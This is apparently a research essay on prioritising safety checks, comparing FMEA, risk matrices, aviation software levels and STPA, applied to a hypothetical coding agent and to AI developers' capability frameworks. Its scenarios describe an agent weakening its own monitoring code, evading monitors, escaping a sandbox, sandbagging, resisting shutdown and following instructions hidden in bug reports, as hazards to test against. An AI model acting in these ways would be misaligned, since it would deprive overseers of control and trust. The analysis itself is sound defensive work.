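Multiplying the ratings is misleading because they only show order. A death, rated 10, is not two and a half times as bad as an effect rated 4. Multiplying also lets a low detection rating offset a high severity rating. A score of 80 can come from 10 × 4 × 2, a possible death that existing checks usually catch, or from 2 × 4 × 10, a barely noticeable nuisance that they never catch.

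Car makers knew about this weakness long before they replaced the score. The manual from their American trade body, AIAG (2008), suggested that engineers not use the score as their main way to assess risk. Quality Digest (2020) notes that the earlier method also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score.

In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the score with a table of "action priorities". The table covers all 1,000 combinations of ratings. It gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection (Gray, 2019, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*). For a High priority, the team must improve the design or its controls, or document why the current controls are enough. For a Medium priority it should do the same, and for a Low priority it need not act.

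The table separates the two failures that score 80, rating the possible death High and the nuisance Low. It only partly solves the first example. In the version of the table in Barsalou's article, 10/2/2 and 4/4/4 are both Low, so the moderate failure no longer outranks the deadly one, but the team need not act on either.

That may be reasonable for a car designer who has good data on how often a part breaks and how well the inspections work. But for someone deciding what to verify, the Low priority is only as reliable as the two ratings of 2. If existing checks are much worse than the team believes and detection should be rated 7, the priority changes from Low to High.

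Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 randomly generated sets of ratings. Of these, 5,141 scored 100 or more, a threshold some companies use, and 3,199 had a High priority. Of the High cases, 249 (about 8%) scored below 100, so a company using that threshold would have overlooked them. Because the ratings were random, the comparison shows how often the methods disagree, but not which one prevents more failures in practice.

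### Risk matrices

A risk matrix combines only likelihood and impact, without detection, usually in a coloured grid. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that such grids can typically compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks correctly and unambiguously. They can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Two routes to harm from the coding agent show how this happens. Suppose the company rates a yearly chance of harm as low up to 10%, medium up to 50% and high above that. It rates a loss as low below $1 million, medium up to $50 million and high above that. It numbers the bands 1 to 3 and multiplies each route's chance number by its loss number.

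| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletion of data | 12% | $25 million | $3 million | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Leak of passwords | 10% | $200 million | $20 million | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The leak is nearly seven times as large a risk, yet it gets the lower score. Its chance falls just inside the lowest band, and its loss gets the same 3 as any loss above $50 million. Cox calls this second problem, where losses of very different sizes get the same score, range compression. A 1% chance of losing $60 million, an expected loss of $0.6 million, would also score 3. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example in which using a US military standard, MIL-STD-882C, puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

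Cox argues that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe failures are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose a team measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a risk medium if one of the two is high, and low if neither is. Suppose also that severity always equals 0.75 minus likelihood for the failures on its list. A failure with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65 is rated medium, although its risk, likelihood times severity, is only 0.065. A failure with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.4 is rated low, although its risk is 0.14. Every medium risk on this list is smaller than every low one, so the team would do better to choose at random.

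An AI developer's list may well have this general shape, with many small errors and a few very unlikely disasters. Real risks do not lie on a neat line, so the developer's matrix won't necessarily get every pair wrong, but the developer cannot assume that the ranking mistakes will cancel out.

Careful design of a risk matrix can prevent the worst mistakes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's conditions for a matrix to agree with a quantitative ranking. One condition is that a cell in the top category must never share an edge with one in the bottom category, because two risks on either side of that edge can be almost identical.

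Another improvement is to make each band ten times as wide as the one below it and add the band numbers instead of multiplying them. If chances of 1–10% are in band 2 and chances above 10% in band 3, and losses of $10–100 million are in band 2 and losses of $100 million to $1 billion in band 3, the deletion and the leak both total 5. The tie hides a sevenfold difference, but it does not reverse the order. With these bands, a risk whose total is higher by two or more always has the larger expected loss.

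Defenders of matrices value them mainly for how they help in meetings. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) writes that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, helps people set priorities somewhat more consistently, and promotes discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Reid makes a stronger defence of rough ratings, arguing that risks normally differ so much that informed guesses are good enough. The leak example counts against this, because the matrix hid a large difference that the company had estimated correctly.

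The discussion can still be worth having. Cox concludes that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. The coding-agent company could record the estimated chance and loss next to each rating, so that anyone who doubts the order can recalculate it. It should not divide its 12 expert-weeks by colour. Cox argues that the categories cannot support an effective division of resources, and they don't show how much a week of testing would reduce each risk, which the allocation rule needs. Cox also found little research on whether matrices improve decisions, which weakens the case for them more than the case against.

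### Ranking by the worst consequence

Aviation engineers instead set the depth of checking by the severity of a failure, without considering its likelihood. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for commercial aircraft software, they assign each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. The level determines which objectives they must meet, such as showing that the program meets its requirements. They must meet some of these "with independence", meaning that the person who checks an item is not the one who produced it. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* lists the objectives for each level, and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the required test coverage.

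| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | As B, plus every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 | As C, plus every decision |
| C | Discomfort or minor injury | 62 | 5 | As D, plus every statement |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 | Every requirement |
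| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but the number of objectives that need a second person rises by 12. Much of the extra scrutiny at level A therefore comes from having someone else check the same work and from covering the code more thoroughly.

To illustrate the coverage terms, suppose the permission software lets the coding agent save a change if the agent has a valid credential and either the change stays inside the sandbox or a person has approved it. Statement coverage requires every line of code to run at least once. Decision coverage requires at least one test in which the software allows the change and one in which it refuses. Testers could try a sandboxed change with a valid credential, then the same change without the credential.

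Those two tests would pass even if a programmer had forgotten the second half of the rule and accepted any valid credential. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. They would add two tests with a valid credential. The first tries an unapproved change outside the sandbox, which exposes the mistake, and the second tries the same change with approval. Four tests are enough here, while testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight.

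Ranking by consequence avoids the flaw in the FMEA score, because a low guess about likelihood cannot push a catastrophic failure down the list. This suits software because, as Reid points out, nobody can give a precise probability that it will fail. The method still depends on judgement, since people may disagree about how bad an uncertain outcome would be. It can also take a lot of effort, because even a simple component that has never failed gets the full set of checks if its failure could bring down the aircraft.

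### What carries over to a learned model

Code coverage means very little for a language model. The program that runs the model is short, and nearly all of it runs for every prompt, so a single harmless question can reach almost every line without revealing anything about how the model would respond to hidden instructions. The model's behavior depends on billions of numbers learned in training, and no line of code corresponds to a rule such as "ignore commands in bug reports".

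TS 42119-2 includes a section on specialist coverage measures. Measures for neural networks can count, for example, how many units the tests have activated, but Reid describes such measures as immature. He suggests black-box testing, in which testers look only at a model's inputs and outputs. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should not matter and check whether the answer changes. For instance, if the coding agent refuses to write a piece of malicious software, it should still refuse after the testers rename all the variables.

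Felderer and Schieferdecker describe a coverage measure that is easier to apply to AI. It is the share of listed assets, threat scenarios and countermeasures that the tests have reached. The coding-agent company could require at least one serious attempt at each route to harm and at least one attack on each safeguard. Reaching 100% on this measure means less than covering every line of a program, because one failed attempt to smuggle instructions into a bug report leaves many other wordings untried, and the list itself may be incomplete.

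Other parts of the aviation method are easier to apply to an AI system. The company can have people who did not build the monitor test it, and can demand level A coverage of the ordinary code around the model, including the permission rule. Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025), in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, likewise keep established practices such as security testing, testing both the parts and their integration, and involving experts in the field. But they warn that an AI system may not divide into parts that engineers can test separately, because some of its behaviour appears only in the whole system.

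### Two orders for the coding agent

Suppose the coding-agent company does an FMEA that lists one important failure for each of the agent's nine parts. The ratings below are invented, and severity refers to the worst effect of each failure.

| Part | Failure | Severity × occurrence × detection | Place by score | Place by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Brings in a bug report with hidden instructions | 8 × 5 × 6 = 240 | 1 | 5 |
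| Model | Writes a security flaw into a customer's program | 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 | 2 | 6= |
| Filters | Let through a request for malicious software | 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 | 3 | 6= |
| System prompt | Unclear wording makes the agent abandon tasks | 3 × 7 × 6 = 126 | 4 | 9 |
| Human review | A reviewer approves a harmful change unread | 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 | 5 | 3= |
| Credentials | Allow the agent to edit the company's monitoring code | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 | 6 | 1= |
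| Tools | A command deletes the wrong folder | 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 | 7 | 8 |
| Sandbox | Lets the agent reach outside systems during a test | 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 | 8 | 3= |
| Monitor | Misses an agent that is changing training code | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 | 9 | 1= |

The monitor ranks last by score, although it ties for first by severity. The system prompt, whose failure would at worst annoy customers, ranks fourth by score but last by severity. If the company had time to check only the four highest-scoring components, it would examine the system prompt and ignore the credentials, the sandbox, the monitor and the human reviewers, the parts that guard against the agent's most harmful actions.

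The 2019 action priorities help only a little. The model becomes High priority, and retrieval, filters and credentials become Medium. The other five parts are Low, so the monitor, the sandbox and human review get the same priority as the system prompt.

The monitor's low score depends heavily on its detection rating of 2. Perhaps the engineers chose that rating because they send the monitor a test alarm every week. In a day or two, a colleague from another team could check the rating by making a harmless but forbidden edit to a copy of the training code. If the monitor misses the edit and nobody notices the miss, the detection rating should be closer to 9. A rating of 9 would raise the score from 40 to 180, move the monitor from last place to third, and change its action priority from Low to High, which would change the plan for all 12 weeks.

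Ranking by severity alone can also put too many parts at the top level. A company that followed the aviation rule strictly would judge each part by the worst outcome it could contribute to, rather than by a single listed failure. Instructions hidden in a bug report might lead the model to weaken the monitoring code, so retrieval and the model would join the monitor, the credentials, the sandbox and human review at the top level. Six of the nine parts would then need the deepest checks, and the company probably could not do them all at once.

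A sensible compromise is to set the minimum amount of testing by consequence and the order by estimated risk. Every part gets a basic test, as in Amland's banking project. Someone who did not build them also checks each of the six parts at the top level, however low its score. The company can then allocate the remaining weeks according to expected loss and how much a week of testing would achieve. It may also be able to reduce the number of top-level parts by changing the design. For example, if the version sold to customers has no credentials for the company's own code, a bug report from a stranger can do much less damage there.

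Even under this plan, engineers examine failures one at a time. Barsalou criticizes FMEA for overlooking failures that need several events to happen together. For example, an agent may be able to weaken its own monitoring only if its credentials are slightly too broad, the reviewer is in a hurry and the monitor does not cover that part of the code. Each of these conditions could look tolerable in its own row of the table.

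## What does hazard analysis find that a list of components misses?

A list of components leaves out the interactions between them. At the coding-agent company, the monitor may report on every session within its target time, and the reviewers may read every change carefully. A harmful change can still take effect if the reviewers approve it before the monitor's report arrives. Because neither part has failed, engineers filling in an FMEA, the table of component failures and their ratings, may never record this problem. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems by examining how the people and machines in a system control one another.

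### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on the method, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its legs, sensors and software all worked as their designers intended. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software treated these signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

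People can be part of the same pattern. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, it touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight, so the thrust reversers, which help slow a plane, stayed off. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner, which made the plane speed up.

STPA is based on a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, takes control actions to keep a process within safe limits. It gets feedback and acts on its beliefs about the process, which engineers call its process model. In Moscow, the pilots' process model was wrong because they believed the reversers were working. STAMP counts late feedback, mistaken beliefs and conflicting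 orders as causes of accidents, along with broken parts.

According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers can safely examine parts one at a time only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and don't affect one another through feedback loops. The coding agent meets none of these conditions. For example, it reads code that it wrote last month, and its explanations influence the people who review its work.

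### The four steps on the coding agent

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Suppose the company starts with one loss, that of control over its own code. Three states of the system could lead to it:

- monitoring or training code contains a change that nobody has independently checked;
- the agent has access to more than its task requires;
- the agent acts faster than the people watching it can respond.

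These resemble three of the eight hazards that Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, identified for a coding agent inside an AI developer. "The monitor fails" is only one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list. Naming it this early could distract the analysts from other causes. The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. The first hazard becomes a rule that someone independent must check every change to monitoring or training code before it takes effect.

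The second step is to map the control structure, which shows who controls what and what each controller learns in return.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight team | The agent and its access | Suspend the agent, withdraw credentials | The monitor's reports on finished sessions |
| Engineer | The agent | Set a task, stop a session, send a change for review | The agent's messages, test results |
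| Reviewer | The company's code | Approve or reject a change | The change, the agent's explanation, test results |
| Agent | Files and tools | Edit files, run commands | File contents, output of commands |

The map already shows two gaps. The reviewer decides whether a change takes effect but does not see the monitor's reports, which go to the oversight team. The oversight team can withdraw credentials but has no feedback about which credentials each agent holds.

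In the third step, the analysts look for circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas state that only four types of unsafe control action are possible.

| Type | Reviewer's approval of a change | Oversight team's suspension of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The reviewer holds back an urgent repair to the monitor | The team lets an agent go on editing monitoring code without permission |
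| Wrongly given | The reviewer approves a change that weakens the monitor | The team suspends an agent halfway through a repair, which leaves the monitor switched off |
| Badly timed | The reviewer approves a change before the monitor's report arrives | The team suspends the agent after its change has taken effect |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, since approval is a single act | The team restores access before anyone has checked the agent's other changes |

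In STPA, analysts keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard should prevent any harm from it, because they analyze the worst case, in which the safeguard fails.

The fourth step is to write scenarios that explain how the control could go wrong. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, describe four kinds, which the company can apply to a suspension that fails to prevent harm:

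- The team decides badly or slowly. It sees the report but has to wait for a manager's consent.
- The feedback is wrong, late or missing. The report sits in a queue behind hundreds of false alarms.
- The order does not reach the agent. The team suspends the wrong session by mistake.
- The order arrives but does not have the intended effect. The session stops, but the release system has already picked up the change.

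This can happen on an ordinary day. Suppose the agent finishes a session at noon and the engineer immediately sends its change for review. The reviewer approves it at 12:10, and the release system puts it into use at 12:15. The monitor's report is due within 30 minutes, a delay that OpenAI has reported for its own monitoring, and it arrives at 12:30. Every component has met its target, yet the change has been in use for 15 minutes before the oversight team hears of it. Faster reviewers would lengthen this gap, although their speed would count as an improvement in a component test.

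From these four steps, the company can draw up a short list of things to verify:

1. Does the company hold changes to monitoring code until the reviewer has seen the monitor's report? Engineers can send a harmless change through a copy of the system and time each stage.
2. How long does a suspension take, from the report to the agent's last action, and does it also stop changes that are waiting for release? A drill would show both.
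3. Which credentials does each agent hold, which did it use last month, and who withdraws the rest?
4. Which sessions does the monitor not cover, and who examines those?
5. How many faulty changes do reviewers catch? The company can add known, harmless faults to a test queue and count.

An FMEA might well have led to the last two, because each concerns a single part. The first three concern connections between parts.

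### What analysts have found in AI systems

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius applied all four steps to a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the sketch, an AI company does not fully trust an agent but lets it run research experiments involving secret code. The agent might send the code to outsiders. Mylius listed 14 people, teams and technical parts, as well as 18 hazards, then traced four of the unsafe control actions back to their causes.

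Several of these causes lie outside the model. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempt to send out code but delays the shutdown, because the company is under competitive pressure to finish the research and the team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the software sends an order to clear the agent's memory, but a bug stops the order from working and no feedback shows the failure. The company could test the agent for months without discovering either problem.

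The safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so these additions do not prove that a careful review without STPA would have missed the same problems. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Mylius also chose the four unsafe actions to show a range of problems rather than the most serious ones.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of prompts for the fourth step. For each point on a control loop, the prompts cover how the characteristics of AI could cause a loss of control. The points include the controller's decision-making, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors, and delays. The paper demonstrates the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

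The prompts may help an analyst who knows safety engineering but not AI. But they cover only a simple control loop in operation. They leave out systems with several agents, systems that can modify their own training, and decisions that people and AI make jointly. The coding-agent company has at least one of these complications if its agents can edit training code.

Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to one system, a coding agent that a developer's own engineers use. They pieced together a typical developer from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws instead of studying a particular company.

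The STPA analysis covered seven control actions by three controllers: the agent, the engineer, and a safety and security team. It found 22 ways those actions could be unsafe. A language model then helped write roughly 250 scenarios, and another copy of the model grouped them into 35 general types. Nine types involve feedback, such as a signal that arrives late or gets lost among routine data. Others involve delay. In one, the safety team sees that it should stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long.

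Carlucci and colleagues also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method engineers developed to find gaps in a system's plan before building it. Analysts take a description of how the system should operate and check whether every control action has someone to carry it out, a process to act on and a source of feedback. Carlucci and colleagues compiled such a description from the public documents and found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points.

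The documents cover monitoring, sandboxes and code review in much more detail than who is in charge of them. They name no person or team responsible for four actions, including pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls. They describe mechanisms that enforce access rules, but not who writes and updates the rules. They also name an official who can allow a model's temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but nobody with a matching power to narrow its use. A developer may well have assigned these duties without publishing the assignments, so these gaps are questions for an auditor to ask rather than proven faults.

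Their third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), deals with controls that work at first but weaken through ordinary use. Analysts divide the work into activities, record how much each one normally varies, and look for ways small variations could add up. Carlucci and colleagues used six activities, including writing code, reviewing changes, monitoring sessions and setting policy.

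In the hazard analysis, the policy activity affects four of the others at once: the engineer's work with the agent, the agent's coding, the review of changes and the monitoring. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions to access rules, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review process unchanged while the agent produces more code. Suppose reviewers have 480 minutes a day for 40 changes, or 12 minutes each. If the agent's output grows to 160 changes, they have three minutes each, though nobody decided to make reviews less thorough. Because the same pressures weaken several safeguards, the company cannot multiply their miss rates as though they were independent.

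Other patterns involve the standards people use to judge the agent. As the agent writes more of the company's tests and documentation, its mistakes can come to seem normal to reviewers. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation alongside its code, which may lead them to confirm the stated purpose instead of judging the code independently. The company could test for this by giving the same faulty changes to two groups of reviewers, showing the explanations to only one group, and comparing how many faults each group catches.

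Nobody has yet confirmed that these patterns occur at a real developer. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how people are supposed to work. The method also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

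Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. The older methods include fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and relatives of FMEA. Leveson and Thomas are leading proponents of STPA, and their handbook gives no figures for any of these comparisons.

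The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a more detailed evaluation. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that about 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA learned the method and applied it to real systems that other teams had already analysed with standard methods. The participants found real flaws that those teams had overlooked. The organisers revealed the known safety problems only afterwards, so the participants could not work backwards from them.

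This is good evidence that STPA can find flaws the standard process misses, but weaker evidence that STPA is the better method, since a second team would probably find something new with any method. The projects were small, many of the conclusions come from surveys of the participants, and Thomas also co-wrote the handbook. A fairer test would give similar teams the same system and number of hours, then count the serious flaws each method found.

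The evidence from Google involves software, though mostly not AI. According to Mylius, Google published a pilot study in 2021 in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects through their analysis. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made with hindsight, and it is easier to connect a defect with an incident once the incident has happened.

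Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe an outage from the same year. A Google program reduced a service's computing quota if the service was not using all of it. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a smaller quota as designed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

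Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas but knew less about where its usage figures came from. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report finding the same imbalance as they analysed more of Google's systems. They say STPA has uncovered hundreds of scenarios before any led to an outage, but they do not compare it with another method. For the coding-agent company, the most useful lesson is probably to test the information that reaches the reviewers and the oversight team as thoroughly as it tests their decisions.

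### The cost, and the analyst's judgement

Critics of STPA object that it takes too long for a fast-moving industry, but estimates of the time vary. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say an analysis takes some weeks of an engineer's time. If the two engineers in Google's pilot spent half their time on it, they used about 22 engineer-weeks, nearly twice the 12 expert-weeks that the coding-agent company has for all its checks.

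The company can save time by concentrating on one loss, as in the example above. Mylius points out that it would still need a detailed map of the control structure, but could then examine only the unsafe actions that lead to that loss. It can reuse much of the map when it analyses other losses or updates the agent.

Expertise may be harder to find than time. Thomas and Van Houdt say a team needs a qualified facilitator, typically someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects. Mylius, however, thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for a pilot in a few weeks. Google has found it needs more trained experts to spread the method, and has developed its own training. It also helps to teach others. Two of the three people who led a workshop exercise on software outages, described in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), work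 at Google.

Another objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts, working from the same documents, would plausibly draw a different map and list different hazards. They list eight hazards and Mylius lists 18, though both studies concern an agent working inside an AI developer. Part of the difference comes from their aims, since Mylius was concerned with stolen code. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to combine hazards if they have more than about seven to ten.

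Using a language model to write the scenarios saves time, but Carlucci and colleagues warn that it can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they treat the resulting list as a set of candidates. The coding-agent company could ask two people to map the control structure separately and then compare their maps. If only one of them draws an arrow from the monitor to the reviewer, they can find out in an afternoon who is right.

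### From a longer list to an order of work

STPA's main limitation for dividing effort is that it makes the list longer without showing where to start. It assigns no probabilities, and because it assumes the worst case, it lists a danger with three good safeguards the same way as a danger with none. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave their results unranked, arguing that estimates of likelihood and severity based on public documents would look more reliable than they are.

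The simplest way to rank the results is by the severity of the loss. Analysts record which hazards each unsafe action can cause and which losses each hazard can cause, so they can pick out every hazard and unsafe action that can lead to the worst loss. This may not narrow the list much. In the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, seven of the eight hazards can lead to a loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure.

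Analysts can also count how many scenarios each constraint would block. Suppose the company has identified 12 scenarios in which a harmful change to its monitoring code stays in use. Removing the agent's credential for that code would block eight of them, holding changes until the monitor's report arrives would block six, and faster suspension would block three. The company should remove the credential first and then count again, because more than one constraint can block the same scenario. If holding changes would block only one of the remaining four scenarios and faster suspension would block three, suspension should come next.

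The count also helps decide how deeply to check. If an agent can still reach the monitoring code through a forgotten account, eight scenarios become possible again, so the credential limit deserves a thorough check. In the study by Carlucci and colleagues, 11 of the 35 general scenarios can result in the safety team failing to stop a model that is producing harmful output. No other unsafe action has as many scenarios, which is a reason to test the stop procedure early. But the count treats all scenarios as equally likely, and an analyst can inflate it by splitting one scenario into several.

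Another option is to start where feedback is weakest, by estimating how long each controller could hold a false belief. At the coding-agent company, a reviewer who approves a harmful change might learn of the mistake half an hour later, from the monitor's report. The oversight team might not discover for months that an agent has credentials it doesn't need, because nobody tells the team. The company should therefore check the credentials first, especially since it can do so in a day or two. This approach would also have drawn attention to Google's pending quota reduction, which went unnoticed for weeks.

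These rankings are best used to choose candidates for the allocation rule, which still requires estimates of each risk and how much a week of testing would reduce it. A developer can measure some of what outsiders have to guess. Carlucci and colleagues suggest recording how much of the agent's activity the monitor covers, how long staff take to act on an alert, how many changes each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the access rules exist and how old they are. If the coding-agent company's logs show that reviewers approved 60 of the last 100 changes to monitoring code before the report arrived, the company has measured how often one step in the scenario happens. It would still have to estimate how often such a change is harmful and how much damage it would do.

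## How do AI developers choose which dangerous capabilities to test?

An STPA of one coding agent can produce hundreds of scenarios, and a general-purpose model can do harm in far more ways. Leading AI developers test for only a few of these harms in depth. They consider only extremely severe harms and concentrate on areas where they can describe how a disaster could happen and, usually, build a test for it.

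Developers usually start with a harm, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, and write a threat model of how an AI model could help cause it. They then work out what the model would have to be able to do, set a capability threshold at that level, and design tests to show how close a model is to it. If they exclude a harm early in this process, they never set a threshold for it, so the rules for deciding which risks to consider matter at least as much as the quality of the tests.

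### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It contains a short list of Tracked Categories, the areas in which the company measures the capabilities of every model the framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance. The risk in a Tracked Category must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
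- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the framework's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

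OpenAI's criteria are pass-or-fail, unlike the ratings in FMEA, so a trivial harm cannot get onto the list just because it is easy to measure. But a catastrophic risk stays off the list if it meets every criterion except measurability.

Under these criteria, the coding-agent company's list would be very different. Requests for malicious software could qualify if the agent were good enough to make serious attacks much more common. The password leak would not qualify, because a loss of $200 million is far below the bar for severity. Sabotage of the company's monitoring code might be severe enough in a leading AI laboratory, but it is hard to measure. These two routes have the largest expected losses in the company's ranking, yet both would fall outside the Tracked Categories. OpenAI set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety measures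 for less severe harms.

Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development.

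In biology and chemistry, for example, a model is rated High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with 2021 tools. It is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the work itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

Within this category, OpenAI tests biological capabilities first, because a biological attack could do more damage than a chemical one, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This saves effort, but it could understate the risk from a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology. OpenAI still builds safeguards against both kinds of attack.

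### The waiting list, and the removal of persuasion

Areas that do not meet the criteria for Tracked Categories but could still contribute to severe harm may become Research Categories. OpenAI develops threat models and tests for these areas and may later make them Tracked Categories. The framework lists five Research Categories, with a possible response for each.

| Research Category | What the model could do | Possible response |
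|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in a test than in real use | Find a test method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Promote it to a Tracked Category |
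| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage controls | Require safeguards that withstand this, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create such a threat undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Persuasion was a separate category in the first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023. OpenAI removed it in 2025 and did not make it a Research Category. The company argued that persuasion risks do not meet its criteria, which require severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It now addresses these risks by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating influence operations. The fifth criterion probably weighs against including persuasion too, since manipulating public opinion tends to cause harm gradually.

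### Has OpenAI replaced the framework?

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI expected to update it again before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, after early evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company wanted a broader approach to combine its safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite.

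On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Astra as Critical under the existing framework, the first model to get that rating. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wanted to require before continuing major training runs.

OpenAI was still using the old categories in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assessed two new models in the same three areas. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and the larger one is also High for self-improvement. The August announcement did not mention the five criteria, so a new version may change how OpenAI protects its models more than how it chooses what to test.

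### A second list to satisfy the law

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The legal document sets a much lower threshold for severity. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI-assisted cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet that threshold but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's.

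The legal document is also broader, covering four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its other list a year earlier.

Manipulation is on the list of risks that companies must assess by law, but this has not yet led to much testing for it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three areas, but its method for manipulation is at an early stage. It believes that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. For loss of control, OpenAI does define three tiers of capability. In the middle tier, a model performs at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI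 calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

### How Google works back from the harm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is organised around Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

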